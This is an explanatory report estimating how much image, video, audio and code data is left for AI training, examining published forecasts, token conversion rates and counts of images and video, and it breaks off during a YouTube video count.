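# How much image, video, audio and code data is left for training AI

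## What it means to run out of training data

Training data is the examples an AI model learns from, such as web pages for a chatbot, captioned photographs for an image generator, or recorded speech for a transcription program. Developers have trained each generation of models on much more data than the one before. People write, film and record only so much, so researchers have tried to estimate when the supply will fall behind demand. Most of their forecasts concern text. Developers now also train on other *modalities*, or kinds of data, such as images, video, audio and code, but estimates of how much of these exists are fewer and rougher.

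The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. The first version, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), covered images as well as text. The researchers rewrote the paper in 2024, and the new figures for text are the usual reference.

A model processes data in small units called *tokens*. A program called a *tokenizer* cuts English text into tokens of about four characters each, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 125,000 tokens. Other tokenizers cut pictures into patches or recordings into short slices of sound.

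### Why models need so much data

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token of a text and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. Common words and facts appear even in small collections of text, but a rare disease or a minor programming language may appear often enough to learn from only in a very large one.

Researchers have measured how the error falls as models and datasets grow. In the formula that Villalobos and colleagues use, the error that training can still remove is

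L = A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the dataset, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. A larger model shrinks A/N^a and leaves B/D^b untouched. If D stops growing, that part of the error stays, however much computing power the developer buys.

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer has to choose between a larger model and a larger dataset. *Compute-optimal training* uses the split that gives the best model for that amount of computation, which a common rule of thumb puts at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so a compute-optimal run on D tokens trains a model with about D/20 parameters and takes about 6 × D/20 × D = 0.3D² FLOP. Compute-optimal training with 100 times as much computation therefore uses 10 times as much data.

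### Stock, flow and dataset size

Training data "runs out" when the dataset for a single model grows as large as everything worth training on. In PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the forecast, compared the demand for text to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because training doesn't use up data the way mining uses up gold. After one developer trains on Wikipedia, a rival can still train on the same pages.

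The *raw stock* is all the data that exists today. The *usable stock* is what remains after removing duplicates, worthless data, data that developers can't access and data they can't legally use. A model can still learn from data it has already seen, though less than from new data, so the *effective stock* is the usable stock multiplied by the gain from repetition. An *epoch* is one complete pass through the training dataset, and the term is unrelated to the institute of the same name. The *dataset size* is the amount of distinct data a model trains on, and the *flow* is the amount of new data that becomes available each year.

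The *exhaustion date* is the year in which the largest training dataset would equal the effective stock if trends continued. This comparison simplifies slightly by treating every token in the projected dataset as unique. A developer close to that date would have only the usable stock and would repeat data to make up the difference. After that date, the existing data would still be available, but developers could add unique data only as fast as new data appeared.

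Villalobos and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 0 to 10% a year, while the datasets used to train large language models have grown about 2.4-fold a year. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes the same mismatch, with web data growing roughly linearly and computing power exponentially. If these trends continue, the data must eventually run out. The dispute is over when that will happen and how much it will matter.

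### The forecast for text

The 2024 forecast starts from three estimates of the raw stock of data. The first covers Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that most open datasets draw on. The second covers the indexed web, the part that search engines list. The third covers the whole web, which also includes what people post behind logins.

| Raw stock of text, 2024 | Median, trillion tokens | 95% interval |
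|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

For the indexed web, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google lists about 250 billion pages, then multiplied by 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and divided by 4 bytes per token. These central values give 438 trillion tokens. Their own estimate is 510 trillion, presumably because they ran simulations over the whole range of each input. The same calculation gives 131 trillion tokens for Common Crawl, which has 75 billion distinct addresses. For the whole web, they estimated that users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that amount to the number of internet users in other years, and added up the years.

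Most of this text is poor training material. The authors judged that developers could use 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance, and that repeating the data could increase its effective size up to fivefold. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a summary they published with the revised paper, puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

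The summary gives the gain from repetition as two- to fivefold. With the low end of both adjustments, 510 trillion × 10% × 2 is about 100 trillion. With the high end, 510 trillion × 40% × 5 is about 1,000 trillion. The geometric midpoints of the two ranges give about 320 trillion, which supports the central estimate. The interval looks slightly too narrow, because this calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the 510 trillion, whose own upper bound is sixteen times its lower bound. If the three uncertainties are independent, the 90% interval should run from roughly 80 to 1,250 trillion.

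The paper projected demand for data from the past growth of datasets and from the computing power developers were expected to have. It estimated that a model would use the full stock at some point between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028. Training on that much text would take about 5×10²⁸ FLOP. By the 0.3D² rule, such a run needs 408 trillion tokens, which is close to the 400 trillion in the paper's charts but well above its headline figure of 300 trillion. A stock of 300 trillion tokens would be enough for a run of only 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP. Because training computation grows about fivefold a year, the discrepancy changes the projected date by less than five months.

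That growth rate is also consistent with the median. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If training compute grows fivefold each year from then, it will reach 100 times that level in just under three years, again in 2028.

Disclosed datasets are still much smaller than the stock. Epoch AI's list of models gives 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, released a year later. That increase matches the 2.4-fold growth in the forecast. DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for its later V4 models, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger of them. That is about a ninth of the effective stock and less than Qwen3's total. Epoch AI's list also gives 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b,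 but only 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day, so the higher figure is probably unreliable. Several leading developers don't publish dataset sizes, so the true maximum could be higher.

Two features of the forecast also apply to other kinds of data. The first is that the date depends heavily on what the estimator subtracts. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues later postponed that date by four years, although nobody had found a large new source of text. They did so mainly because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text can outperform books and papers, which raised the estimated stock of good text fivefold, and that models can usefully train on the same data more than once, which raised it another two- to fivefold.

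The date when the data runs out depends only weakly on the size of the stock. When datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a tenfold error in the stock shifts the date by about 2.6 years. Many developers also *overtrain*, which means they train a small model on more data than is compute-optimal to make it cheaper to run. With five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the median date moves earlier, to 2027. With a hundred times, it would have been 2025, but no reliable disclosed figure suggests that this happened.

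Progress need not stop when the data runs out. A developer can keep enlarging the model on the same data, which shrinks the error due to limited model size (A/N^a) until the error due to limited data (B/D^b) dominates. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could provide gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, at a rising cost, before performance levels off. They expected new data sources or more efficient methods to arrive in time.

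### Why other modalities need their own estimates

The method for text does not transfer directly, partly because the units differ. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts tokens for text, pictures for images and clips for video, and warns that sizes are comparable only within one domain. Mixed datasets make comparison harder. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, quotes the developers of Kimi K2.5 on their training set of about 15 trillion "mixed visual and text tokens". Outsiders cannot work out the number of pictures from that total.

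Images, video and audio can be counted in the same unit as text by estimating their *text-token equivalent*, the number of text tokens that would be as useful for training. Villalobos and colleagues assumed roughly 30 tokens for an image and the same for a second of video, and concluded that adding both would barely change their forecast. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report from the same institute, instead assumes that existing tokenizers give a fair measure, and finds that non-text data might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. On that basis, human-written text might run out before 2030, but data as a whole would not. Much of the disagreement between the two works comes from their different assumptions about equivalence, and *AI in 2030* acknowledges that the right one is unclear.

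Ownership also differs. Anyone can download Common Crawl, whereas a great deal of video is on YouTube, whose owner, Google, trains its own models. Villalobos and colleagues doubted that any developer could combine the text on rival closed platforms in one training run. There is more reason to doubt this for video, because closed platforms hold so much of it.

Datasets for different kinds of data also grow at different speeds. *Trends in training dataset sizes* (Villalobos and Ho, 2022), an early survey, found that language datasets grew by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year and vision datasets by 0.11, or about 70% and 29%. At those rates, a tenfold increase takes a little over four years for language and nine for vision. The vision figure predates the effect of a few very large image collections that appeared from around 2016, so it describes past growth and not the current rate. Still, applying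 the text trend to images or audio would be a guess.

Data can also be plentiful overall while the kind needed for training is scarce. Much image and speech training relies on *paired data*, in which each item comes with a matching description or label, such as a photograph with a caption or a recording with a transcript. Unlabelled photographs add to the total stock of images but not to the paired stock. For code, the shortage is in high-quality examples, which *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists among the kinds of data in acutely short supply.

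Finally, developers can manufacture some kinds of data more easily than others. *Synthetic data* is training data that a model or simulator produces, such as the views from a flight simulator, rather than data recorded from people or the world. Code is well suited to this because a computer can run a generated program against tests and discard the failures. No comparable test exists for whether a generated street scene is true to life. However, new footage is easier to record than new prose is to write, because a camera can be left running at almost no cost.

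An estimate for any of these modalities therefore starts by converting the data into text-token equivalents, so that quantities can be compared. The estimator then counts how much data exists and how much people add each year. After subtracting data that is low-quality, duplicated, inaccessible or unlawful to use, and allowing for training on the same data more than once, the estimator compares the remainder with the growth of training datasets to find an exhaustion date. How much that date matters depends on whether synthetic data or another modality can substitute for what is missing. If neither can, the last step is to infer where progress in capabilities would slow first.

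## Converting images, video and sound into tokens

Different tokenizers split the same text into fairly similar numbers of tokens. When Villalobos and colleagues ran three text tokenizers on the same thousand web pages, they got averages of 621, 645 and 653 tokens per page. Token counts for code vary more. GPT-2's tokenizer averages about 2.5 characters of code per token and a later OpenAI tokenizer about 3.8, so the same program has roughly 50% more tokens under the older one.

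Pictures and recordings have no comparable rate. Published figures for a single image range from 2 tokens to more than 16,000, and the choice of rate can determine whether non-text data matters at all. An August 2024 Epoch AI analysis of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030 estimated that the internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The table converts both to tokens at four rates. The first three are the analysis's low, central and high rates, and the fourth is the 1,024 tokens per image used by Meta's Chameleon model. The last column adds the result to the 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web and shows how much later the data would run out if datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year and if filtering and repetition affected all the data alike.

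| Text tokens per image or second of video | Images and video together, trillion tokens | Delay to the exhaustion date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1 month |
| 22 | 440 | 9 months |
| 290 | 5,800 | 2.9 years |
| 1,024 | 20,480 | 4.2 years |

At 2 tokens, a forecaster can ignore images and video. At 290, a forecast of 2028 becomes one of about 2031.

At Epoch AI's central rate of 22 tokens per image, the images come to 220 trillion tokens, less than half as many as the text, and the video comes to the same total. Because the computation for a compute-optimal run grows with the square of the data, the combined 950 trillion tokens would allow a run about 3.5 times as large as the text alone would. Epoch AI's own numbers therefore don't support its conclusion, drawn from the same rate, that images and video might each contribute as much as text and together allow training runs ten times larger.

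### What an image token measures

An image tokenizer has an encoder, a neural network that compresses a picture into a short list of codes, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. In many systems each code is the number of an entry in a fixed dictionary, much as a text token is the number of a word or word fragment. Other systems use lists of continuous values instead. In either case the designer decides how many codes to allow. More codes preserve more detail but require more computation, because the model has more tokens to process.

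The token count therefore depends on how much detail a developer chooses to encode. An encoder may use hundreds of codes to reproduce the texture of the sand in a photograph of a beach, although a model learns little from the position of each grain. A text-token equivalent should count only information that improves the model.

The number of tokens an image becomes depends on its size and the model's settings. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, part of the documentation for its Gemini models, lists 258 tokens for an image of up to 384 pixels on each side, and 258 tokens for every tile of 768 by 768 pixels in a larger image. Qianwen's *token counting*, a guide to Alibaba's Qwen models, gives about 326 tokens per image by default, because the software first shrinks large pictures. A high-resolution mode, meant for tasks such as reading small print, uses up to 16,384 tokens, about fifty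 times as many.

These rates apply when customers use a finished model, and training may use different ones. If training used the same rates, including Google's 263 tokens per second of video, the 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video would come to about 5,200 trillion tokens. That is ten times the text on the indexed web, in line with the estimate in *AI in 2030*.

### How an image came to be worth 30 tokens

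The lowest estimates come from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained models on captioned web images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then compared how well a model predicted a caption when it had the image and when it had a blank instead. The image provided about 8 *nats* of information about the caption (a nat is about 1.44 bits). An average text token in the captions carried 2.6 nats, so the image gave the model about as much information as three tokens, or two to three words.

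This method measures only the information that an image and its caption share. Web captions often have little to do with the picture, as the researchers noted, so the result would be low even for a perfect model. In the same experiments, they estimated the entire information content of such a tiny image, meaning everything about its pixels that an ideal model still couldn't predict, at 6,806 nats. At 2.6 nats per token, that is about 2,600 text tokens, compared with 3 under the first method.

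Much of the larger figure is presumably visual noise, but some of the fine detail is useful. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to recognise objects, larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where their pixel predictions had almost stopped improving.

Villalobos and colleagues settled on about 30 tokens, the geometric mean of a lower bound of 3 and an upper bound in the hundreds, which is what image encoders use. The geometric mean is a sensible choice when the bounds are a hundredfold apart, but no experiment supports 30 specifically.

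Their published total for video, which uses the same rate, is wrong. They assumed that people had uploaded 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute for ten years, and that YouTube held 7% of all video. At 30 tokens per second, this gives about 4,050 trillion tokens, but their table has 1,350 trillion, the result at 10 tokens per second.

### The correction for dictionary size

Epoch AI's later figure of 22 is based on TiTok, a compact encoder that *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation* (2024) introduced. TiTok represents a 256 by 256 pixel picture with only 32 codes. A code from a dictionary of 2^k entries can carry at most k bits, and TiTok's dictionary is smaller than a typical text tokenizer's, so Epoch AI counted each code as less than one text token. Taking 2^11 entries for TiTok and 2^16 for text, it calculated 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. The top of its range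 comes from an encoder that uses 256 codes and a dictionary of 2^18 entries, which gives 256 × 18/16 = 288, or about 290. Epoch AI left Chameleon's 1,024 outside the range because the other evidence suggested a lower figure and it expected encoders to become more efficient.

TiTok's dictionary has 2^12 entries, according to *Semantic One-Dimensional Tokenizer for Image Reconstruction and Generation* (2026), so the result should have been 24. This correction raises the central total only slightly, from 440 to 480 trillion tokens. Picture size matters more, since TiTok needs at least 64 codes for an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

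It is also doubtful that 32 codes capture enough of a picture. On a standard score that compares the overall statistics of rebuilt and original images, TiTok does about as well as an older encoder whose representation is eight times larger. Its images look plausible as a set but are individually inaccurate, with a pixel-by-pixel score of 15.6 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about a sixth of the full brightness range. The encoder in the 2026 paper reduces that error to about 7%, but it uses 256 codes and a dictionary of 2^32 entries. By Epoch AI's method, that is 512 text tokens per image, well above the top of Epoch's range, so a newer design does not necessarily lower the rate.

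The dictionary correction has a more basic weakness, because the size of a dictionary only limits how much information a code can carry. A text token could carry 16 bits, but the preceding words make much of it predictable, and the 2.6 nats that Henighan and colleagues measured is less than 4 bits. They also tested images encoded with a dictionary of 4,096 entries, the same size as TiTok's. Each of those codes carried about 4.1 nats that even an ideal model couldn't have predicted. This suggests that an image code contains more information than a text token, but the correction is based on the opposite assumption. It isn't known how much of that information is worth learning.

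### Video and sound

Epoch AI used the same range of tokens for a second of video as for an image, with speech as the basis for the low end and a full image for the high end. File sizes in the same analysis suggest a value near the low end. A high-resolution photograph is about 2 megabytes, and an hour of video is about 1 gigabyte, or 0.28 megabytes per second. Because successive frames are so alike, a second of compressed video takes up about a seventh of the space of one photograph. If an image is worth 22 tokens, a second of video would be worth about 3, and the central total for images and video would fall from 440 trillion to about 250 trillion tokens.

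Google's rate of 263 tokens per second is based on the model processing one frame every second. Tech Dev Notes (2026), an independent log of changes to developer documentation, reports that Google restricted this rate to "static" processing on 1 September 2026. In the newer "agentic" mode, a model loads only the parts of the transcript, frames and sound that it needs, so the same film no longer has a fixed token count.

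For audio, Epoch AI started from neural codecs, programs that compress sound with a neural network. The best of them need less than 1.5 kilobits per second to compete with standard formats that use far more. A text token is 16 bits, so 1,500 bits equal about 94 tokens, and Epoch AI put the rate at under 100 tokens per second. A transcript needs only roughly 3 text tokens per second, because people speak at up to about 160 words per minute. Gemini uses 32 tokens per second, which is between the two. The upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of publicly available audio is a trillion seconds, which is about 100 trillion tokens at the codec rate and 3 trillion at the transcript rate.

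The appropriate rate depends on what the developer is building. A transcript is enough to add facts and arguments to a language model's training text. It leaves out tone, accent and the speaker's identity, which a model needs to speak naturally, and it is almost useless for instrumental music. Codec tokens capture these vocal details and music, as well as background noise.

Epoch AI estimated that transcribing 30 million podcasts, at 10 minutes each and 3 tokens per second, would yield 2.7 billion tokens. The correct product is 54 billion, which is still only about 0.01% of the text on the indexed web.

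### The 9,000 trillion tokens of Cosmos

NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate video that predicts how a physical scene will develop, to help train robots and self-driving cars. In January 2025, Liu wrote in *NVIDIA Makes Cosmos World Foundation Models Openly Available* that the company had trained them on "9,000 trillion tokens from 20 million hours" of footage. That token count is about eighteen times Epoch AI's figure for all text on the indexed web, and would make the Cosmos training dataset by far the largest ever disclosed.

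The company's technical paper, *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), confirms the 20 million hours but describes them as raw video, at resolutions from 720p to 4K. The researchers cut this footage into shots, discarded poor or repetitive ones, and kept about 100 million clips of 2 to 60 seconds for the main stage of training. Even at a full minute each, these clips would total about 1.7 million hours, a twelfth of the raw footage.

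*NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset*, an independent reconstruction, shows where the figure of 9,000 trillion tokens probably came from. It assumes 30 frames per second at 1920 × 1080 pixels. One of the Cosmos tokenizers compresses video eightfold in time, height and width, so every eight frames become 240 × 135 = 32,400 tokens. That is 121,500 tokens per second, or about 8,750 trillion for 20 million hours. The total evidently covers the raw footage, not the selected clips.

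The computing power reported in the paper also rules out training on 9,000 trillion tokens. NVIDIA trained all the models in three months on 10,000 H100 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the values Epoch AI uses for the H100, the cluster could perform about 3×10²⁵ FLOP in that time. A single pass over that many tokens would take about 2×10²⁶ FLOP for the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters. That is seven times what the cluster could have done for all the models together.

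The same 20 million hours, or 72 billion seconds, give very different token totals under other conversions. The first three rows use tokenizers from the Cosmos paper and assume the same frame rate and resolution as the reconstruction. Each tokenizer's name gives its compression in time, height and width.

| Conversion | Tokens per second | 20 million hours, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 4×8×8 | 243,000 | 17,500 |
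| Cosmos 8×8×8 | 121,500 | 8,750 |
| Cosmos 8×16×16 | 30,400 | 2,190 |
| Gemini, static processing | 263 | 19 |
| Epoch AI's central rate | 22 | 1.6 |

The Cosmos models process tokens at about the rate of the 8×16×16 tokenizer. Some use that tokenizer, and the others use 8×8×8 but then merge every four neighbouring tokens into one. So the headline total is about four times too high even as a count of the tokens the models would process if they trained on all the raw footage. If Cosmos were equivalent to 1.6 trillion text tokens, it would be about a tenth the size of Llama 3's text dataset.

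### Choosing a unit

The number of tokens a model processes determines how much computation a training run takes, how much video fits into the model's input and what a customer pays, so these tokens are the right unit for estimating all three.

A forecaster needs text-token equivalents to estimate whether images can make up for a shortage of text. The direct way to measure them would be to train one model on text alone and another on text plus images, then see how much extra text the first needs to match the second. None of the rates above comes from such an experiment. Epoch AI calls its range "an extremely rough guess" and notes that research on how learning transfers between modalities is scarce. There may be no single rate, since a photograph could be worth hundreds of tokens to a model learning to recognise objects and nothing to one learning algebra. Until someone measures this, a forecast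 that combines modalities should give its result at several rates, as in the first table.

Some forecasts don't require converting data into tokens. To estimate when images will run out, a developer of image generators can compare the number of images in the largest training set with the number that exist, because any conversion rate would multiply both numbers equally and cancel out. The same is true for hours of video or speech of similar quality.

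Raw counts also let readers check a token total, or redo it when tokenizers change. Anyone who publishes a token total should therefore also give the number of images or hours, the resolution, the frame rate and the tokenizer. Token totals can mislead without these details. According to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on 20 trillion tokens, which included nearly a billion images and 400 million real and synthetic videos. That is 99.8% fewer tokens than the first Cosmos models used, but the number of videos had probably grown, since the first models trained on about 100 million clips.

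## Counting the images

Epoch AI's figure of 10 trillion images on the internet is an estimate of how many photographs people have taken. Owners may delete their photographs, leave them on a phone or post them without a description, so the number left for a developer to train on is far smaller.

### Photographs taken

The simplest method multiplies the number of photographs people take each year by the number of years they have been accumulating. Epoch AI started from a market forecast of about 1 trillion a year and concluded that the total was probably close to 10 trillion. This estimate includes photographs that people never posted.

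The yearly number has grown since then. The forecast came from Rise Above Research, a consulting firm for the digital imaging industry. Mylio, which makes photo-management software, quotes the firm's estimate for 2022 as 1.5 trillion photos, and The Dead Pixels Society's *Rise Above Research estimates 1.6 trillion photos will be taken in 2023* gives its estimate for the following year. PetaPixel's *The Number of Photos Taken in 2025* (2025) gives 1.9 trillion for 2024 and 2.1 trillion for 2025, from a website called Photutorial. If we assume 1 trillion for each year from 2016 to 2021, the total for the ten years to 2025 is about 13 trillion.

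Photutorial's numbers may be unreliable. byThom's *The Numbers Don't Add Up* points out that Photutorial's figure for 2021, 1.2 trillion, disagrees with the 1.12 trillion in one of its own sources. The PetaPixel article says that people take 5.3 billion photographs a day worldwide and that the average American takes 20. At that rate, about 340 million Americans would take 6.8 billion a day, more than the worldwide total. Photutorial's yearly totals are similar to those of Rise Above Research, but this is weak support because Photutorial uses data from that firm.

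Counts of photographs also leave out charts, drawings and computer graphics, which are common on the web.

### Pictures posted to platforms

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues instead added up what people post. They began with the 3.2 billion pictures a day that people shared on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and WhatsApp in 2015, and guessed that this had grown to between 5 and 20 billion. Assuming that people share each picture 5 to 15 times, they arrived at 170 billion to 1 trillion distinct pictures a year. Evans independently estimated in *How many pictures?* that people shared 2 to 3 trillion photographs across all networks in 2015. Dividing that by the same 5 to 15 shares per picture gives a similar result of 130 to 600 billion.

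Villalobos and colleagues then added YouTube, counting each second of usable video as one image. They assumed that 10 to 50% of footage was usable and got 120 to 620 billion images a year. They cite 500 hours of uploads per minute, which would give 95 to 470 billion, but their range matches 650 hours. They then assumed that yearly image production had always been proportional to the number of internet users, and added up the years to reach 9.48 trillion images.

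This total should not include the video, especially if a forecast also counts video separately. At the middle of each range, the video supplies about 40% of the yearly images, so without it the platforms would hold fewer than 6 trillion. The assumption that the average internet user posted as many pictures in 2005 as in 2022 probably inflates the total too, because far more people had a camera phone in 2022.

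The paper's other estimate, based on data from Rise Above Research, is 1.28 trillion images. This is less than the 1.5 trillion photographs that the firm says people took in 2022 alone. The calculation uses only 50 to 200 billion images for that year, without explanation. The authors may have made a tenfold error, since 500 billion to 2 trillion would fit the firm's figure. Correcting it would raise the estimate to 12.8 trillion, much closer to the platform total.

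| Images in 2022, trillions | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 9.48 | 5.02–17.9 |
| External market estimate | 1.28 | 0.65–2.58 |
| Combined, as printed | 4.36 | 8.11–23 |
| Combined, with the likely correction | 4.36 | 0.811–23 |

The combined estimate grows by about 8% a year. Its printed interval must be wrong, because it excludes both the estimate's median and the whole range of the external estimate. The lower bound is probably a misprint for 0.811 trillion, because the geometric midpoint of 0.811 trillion and 23 trillion is 4.32 trillion, almost exactly the published median.

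The paper's summary repeats the wrong bound and says the stock is three to four orders of magnitude larger than the largest image dataset of the time, which had 3 billion pictures. With the corrected bound, the low end of the stock estimate is only 270 times the size of that dataset, or 2.4 orders of magnitude larger.

If the external estimate has an error in its exponent, the combined median should also rise, to about 11 trillion, or 8.5 trillion without the video. That is close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 10 trillion, although both depend on the same market research. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, advise treating their image totals as lower bounds because they spent less time on images than on text. That advice makes sense for a count of all existing pictures, but not for a count of those a developer could download.

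### Stored, reachable and described

| What the figure counts | Estimate | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs taken | 2.1 trillion a year | 2025 |
| Photographs stored | over 12 trillion | 2025 |
| Pictures in Google's image index | 136 billion | 2025 |
| Pictures with text in CommonPool, a public collection | 12.8 billion | 2023 |
| CommonPool pictures that still download at a useful size | about 5 billion (extrapolated) | 2026 |

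Rise Above Research estimated that close to 10 trillion photographs were stored in 2023. The Dead Pixels Society's *Rise Above Research estimates more than 2.5 trillion images will be taken* gives a figure of over 12 trillion for 2025. The stored total is therefore growing by about 1 trillion a year, or roughly 10%. People take about 2 trillion photographs a year, so they seem to keep only about half.

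The estimate of about 12 trillion stored images may be too low. Google reported in May 2025 that Google Photos held more than 9 trillion photographs and videos. That would leave only about 3 trillion images for every other service, phone and hard disk, unless Google's total includes many videos and copies. Most of these pictures are in private accounts.

The only available figure for publicly reachable pictures is poor. PetaPixel, again relaying Photutorial, says that Google Images indexes 136 billion, or just under 1% of the photographs in existence. Google's web index has roughly 250 billion pages, so that is about one picture for every two pages. This seems low, since many pages have several pictures, though sites also reuse logos and stock photographs. Developers have already trained a model on 100 billion images, so the true number is unlikely to be much lower than 136 billion, and it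 could plausibly be several times higher.

This greatly affects forecasts that combine images with text. At Epoch AI's central rate of 22 text tokens per image, 136 billion images equal 3 trillion tokens, compared with 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web. Even at 1,024 tokens per image, they equal 139 trillion, about a quarter of the text. Epoch AI's total of 220 trillion tokens for images covers mostly private photographs, whereas the text total covers public pages. A fair comparison would use public pages for both, or include private messages and documents in the text.

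The captions in paired image data usually come from *alt text*, a short description that web authors can add to an image for people who can't see it. None of these counts shows how many of the 136 billion pictures have alt text, or how often it is accurate. The public collections provide only a minimum.

### The public collections and their dead links

The largest of these collections is CommonPool, which researchers released in April 2023 as part of the DataComp project. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes how its curators extracted image addresses and alt text from Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, removed repeats and managed to download 16.8 billion images. After discarding sexual or offensive material and pictures that appear in standard tests, they had 12.8 billion. They published the addresses and the text but not the pictures,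 so users have to download each picture from its original site.

LAION-5B, which a German nonprofit released a year before CommonPool, had about 5 billion pairs from the same source. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that 700 million of the images in LAION-5B were duplicates. LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023, after a researcher found that it linked to child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION says it removed 2,236 links, which hardly affects the total of about 5.5 billion. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, so together they contain well under 18 billion distinct pairs.

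The newer releases described here are smaller and mainly supply rewritten captions for images that older collections already listed. The largest, from *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), has captions for about 490 million images, two-thirds of which come from DataComp.

Lists of links lose value as websites change. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) reported that about 10% of the LAION-5B links tested were dead. Oh and colleagues ran a much larger test on DataComp. By 3 April 2026 they had tried 372 million links, and 76.1% still returned an image. Only 39.6% gave a usable one, mainly because the researchers rejected images with a shorter side of less than 256 pixels, which caused a bigger loss than dead links did.

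Every CommonPool link worked when the curators first downloaded the images, so a survival rate of 76.1% after three years means a loss of about 9% a year. Web pages disappear more slowly. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites a Pew Research finding that about 38% of the pages that existed in 2013 were gone a decade later, a loss of less than 5% a year.

Some of the missing pictures are still online. In just over a quarter of the failed downloads, the website refused the request, possibly to block automated downloads. Not counting those refusals, the loss would be about 6% a year. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that a working link may also lead to a different picture if the site's owner has replaced the original.

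If all of CommonPool matched the links in this test, about 9.7 billion of its images would still download and 5.1 billion would be large enough to use. This extrapolation is rough because the researchers tested only 3% of the pool and did not choose those links at random from the whole pool.

A dead link doesn't necessarily reduce the world's stock of images, because the same picture may be available elsewhere. But it puts newcomers at a disadvantage, since a developer who downloaded the collection in 2023 may still have the full set. Public Domain 12M avoids dead links by storing the pictures themselves, but it has only about 12.4 million, a thousandth as many as CommonPool.

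### Scarce kinds of picture

Researchers can estimate how many images of one kind a large collection contains by checking a sample. Hong and colleagues took a random sample of 12.8 million CommonPool entries, a thousandth of the pool, and estimated that the whole pool contains at least 136,000 images of résumés, or about one image in 94,000.

The same method would work for any kind of picture that a program or a person can recognise, but it is imprecise for rare kinds. A subject that appears in one picture in a million would have 12,800 examples in the full pool but only about 13 in a sample of this size, which is enough to measure its share to within roughly 30%.

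The number of diagrams can be roughly estimated from the number of scientific papers, which Villalobos and colleagues put at up to 170 million in English. Assuming five figures per paper, there would be about 850 million charts, diagrams and photographs. That is less than 0.01% of 10 trillion images, but it equals about 7% of CommonPool. Most of these figures also have captions written by experts, so they would add more to the supply of paired data than the same number of typical images.

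The number of medical scans is harder to estimate because hospitals keep most of them in their own archives. Epoch AI judged that medical data was unlikely to expand the total stock of training data much, but it supported this with figures for genetic sequences, not scans. Even if the judgement is right, it concerns the total for general training. A developer building a model to read X-rays needs to know how many X-rays have a reliable diagnosis attached, which can't be worked out from the photograph counts or the web collections.

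The published totals don't separate Western from non-Western scenes either. The one national figure, Photutorial's American average, is impossible. Rise Above Research reports which regions take the most photographs, but that doesn't show how many of them reach public pages with usable text. Estimating the split would require sampling a collection such as CommonPool and identifying each scene's location from the picture itself, because a website's address often doesn't show where a photograph was taken.

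Some specialized kinds of images are plentiful because enthusiasts have collected them. Danbooru, a site where fans label anime drawings, supplies about 11.3 million of the images that Oh and colleagues captioned, nearly as many as Public Domain 12M contains.

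## Counting the video

Google discloses little about how much video YouTube holds, so researchers have estimated it by guessing video addresses at random. In 2024 the site had almost 15 billion public videos, totaling about 9 trillion seconds, or 2.5 billion hours. TikTok may hold nearly as much. Much less is known about the kinds of footage that robot developers want most.

### Guessing addresses on YouTube

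Every YouTube video has an 11-character code in its address. The first ten characters can each take 64 values and the last only 16, which makes 64¹⁰ × 16 = 2⁶⁴, or about 18.4 quintillion, possible codes. Almost none of them lead to a video. If a researcher tries enough random codes, however, the share that work gives an estimate of the total:

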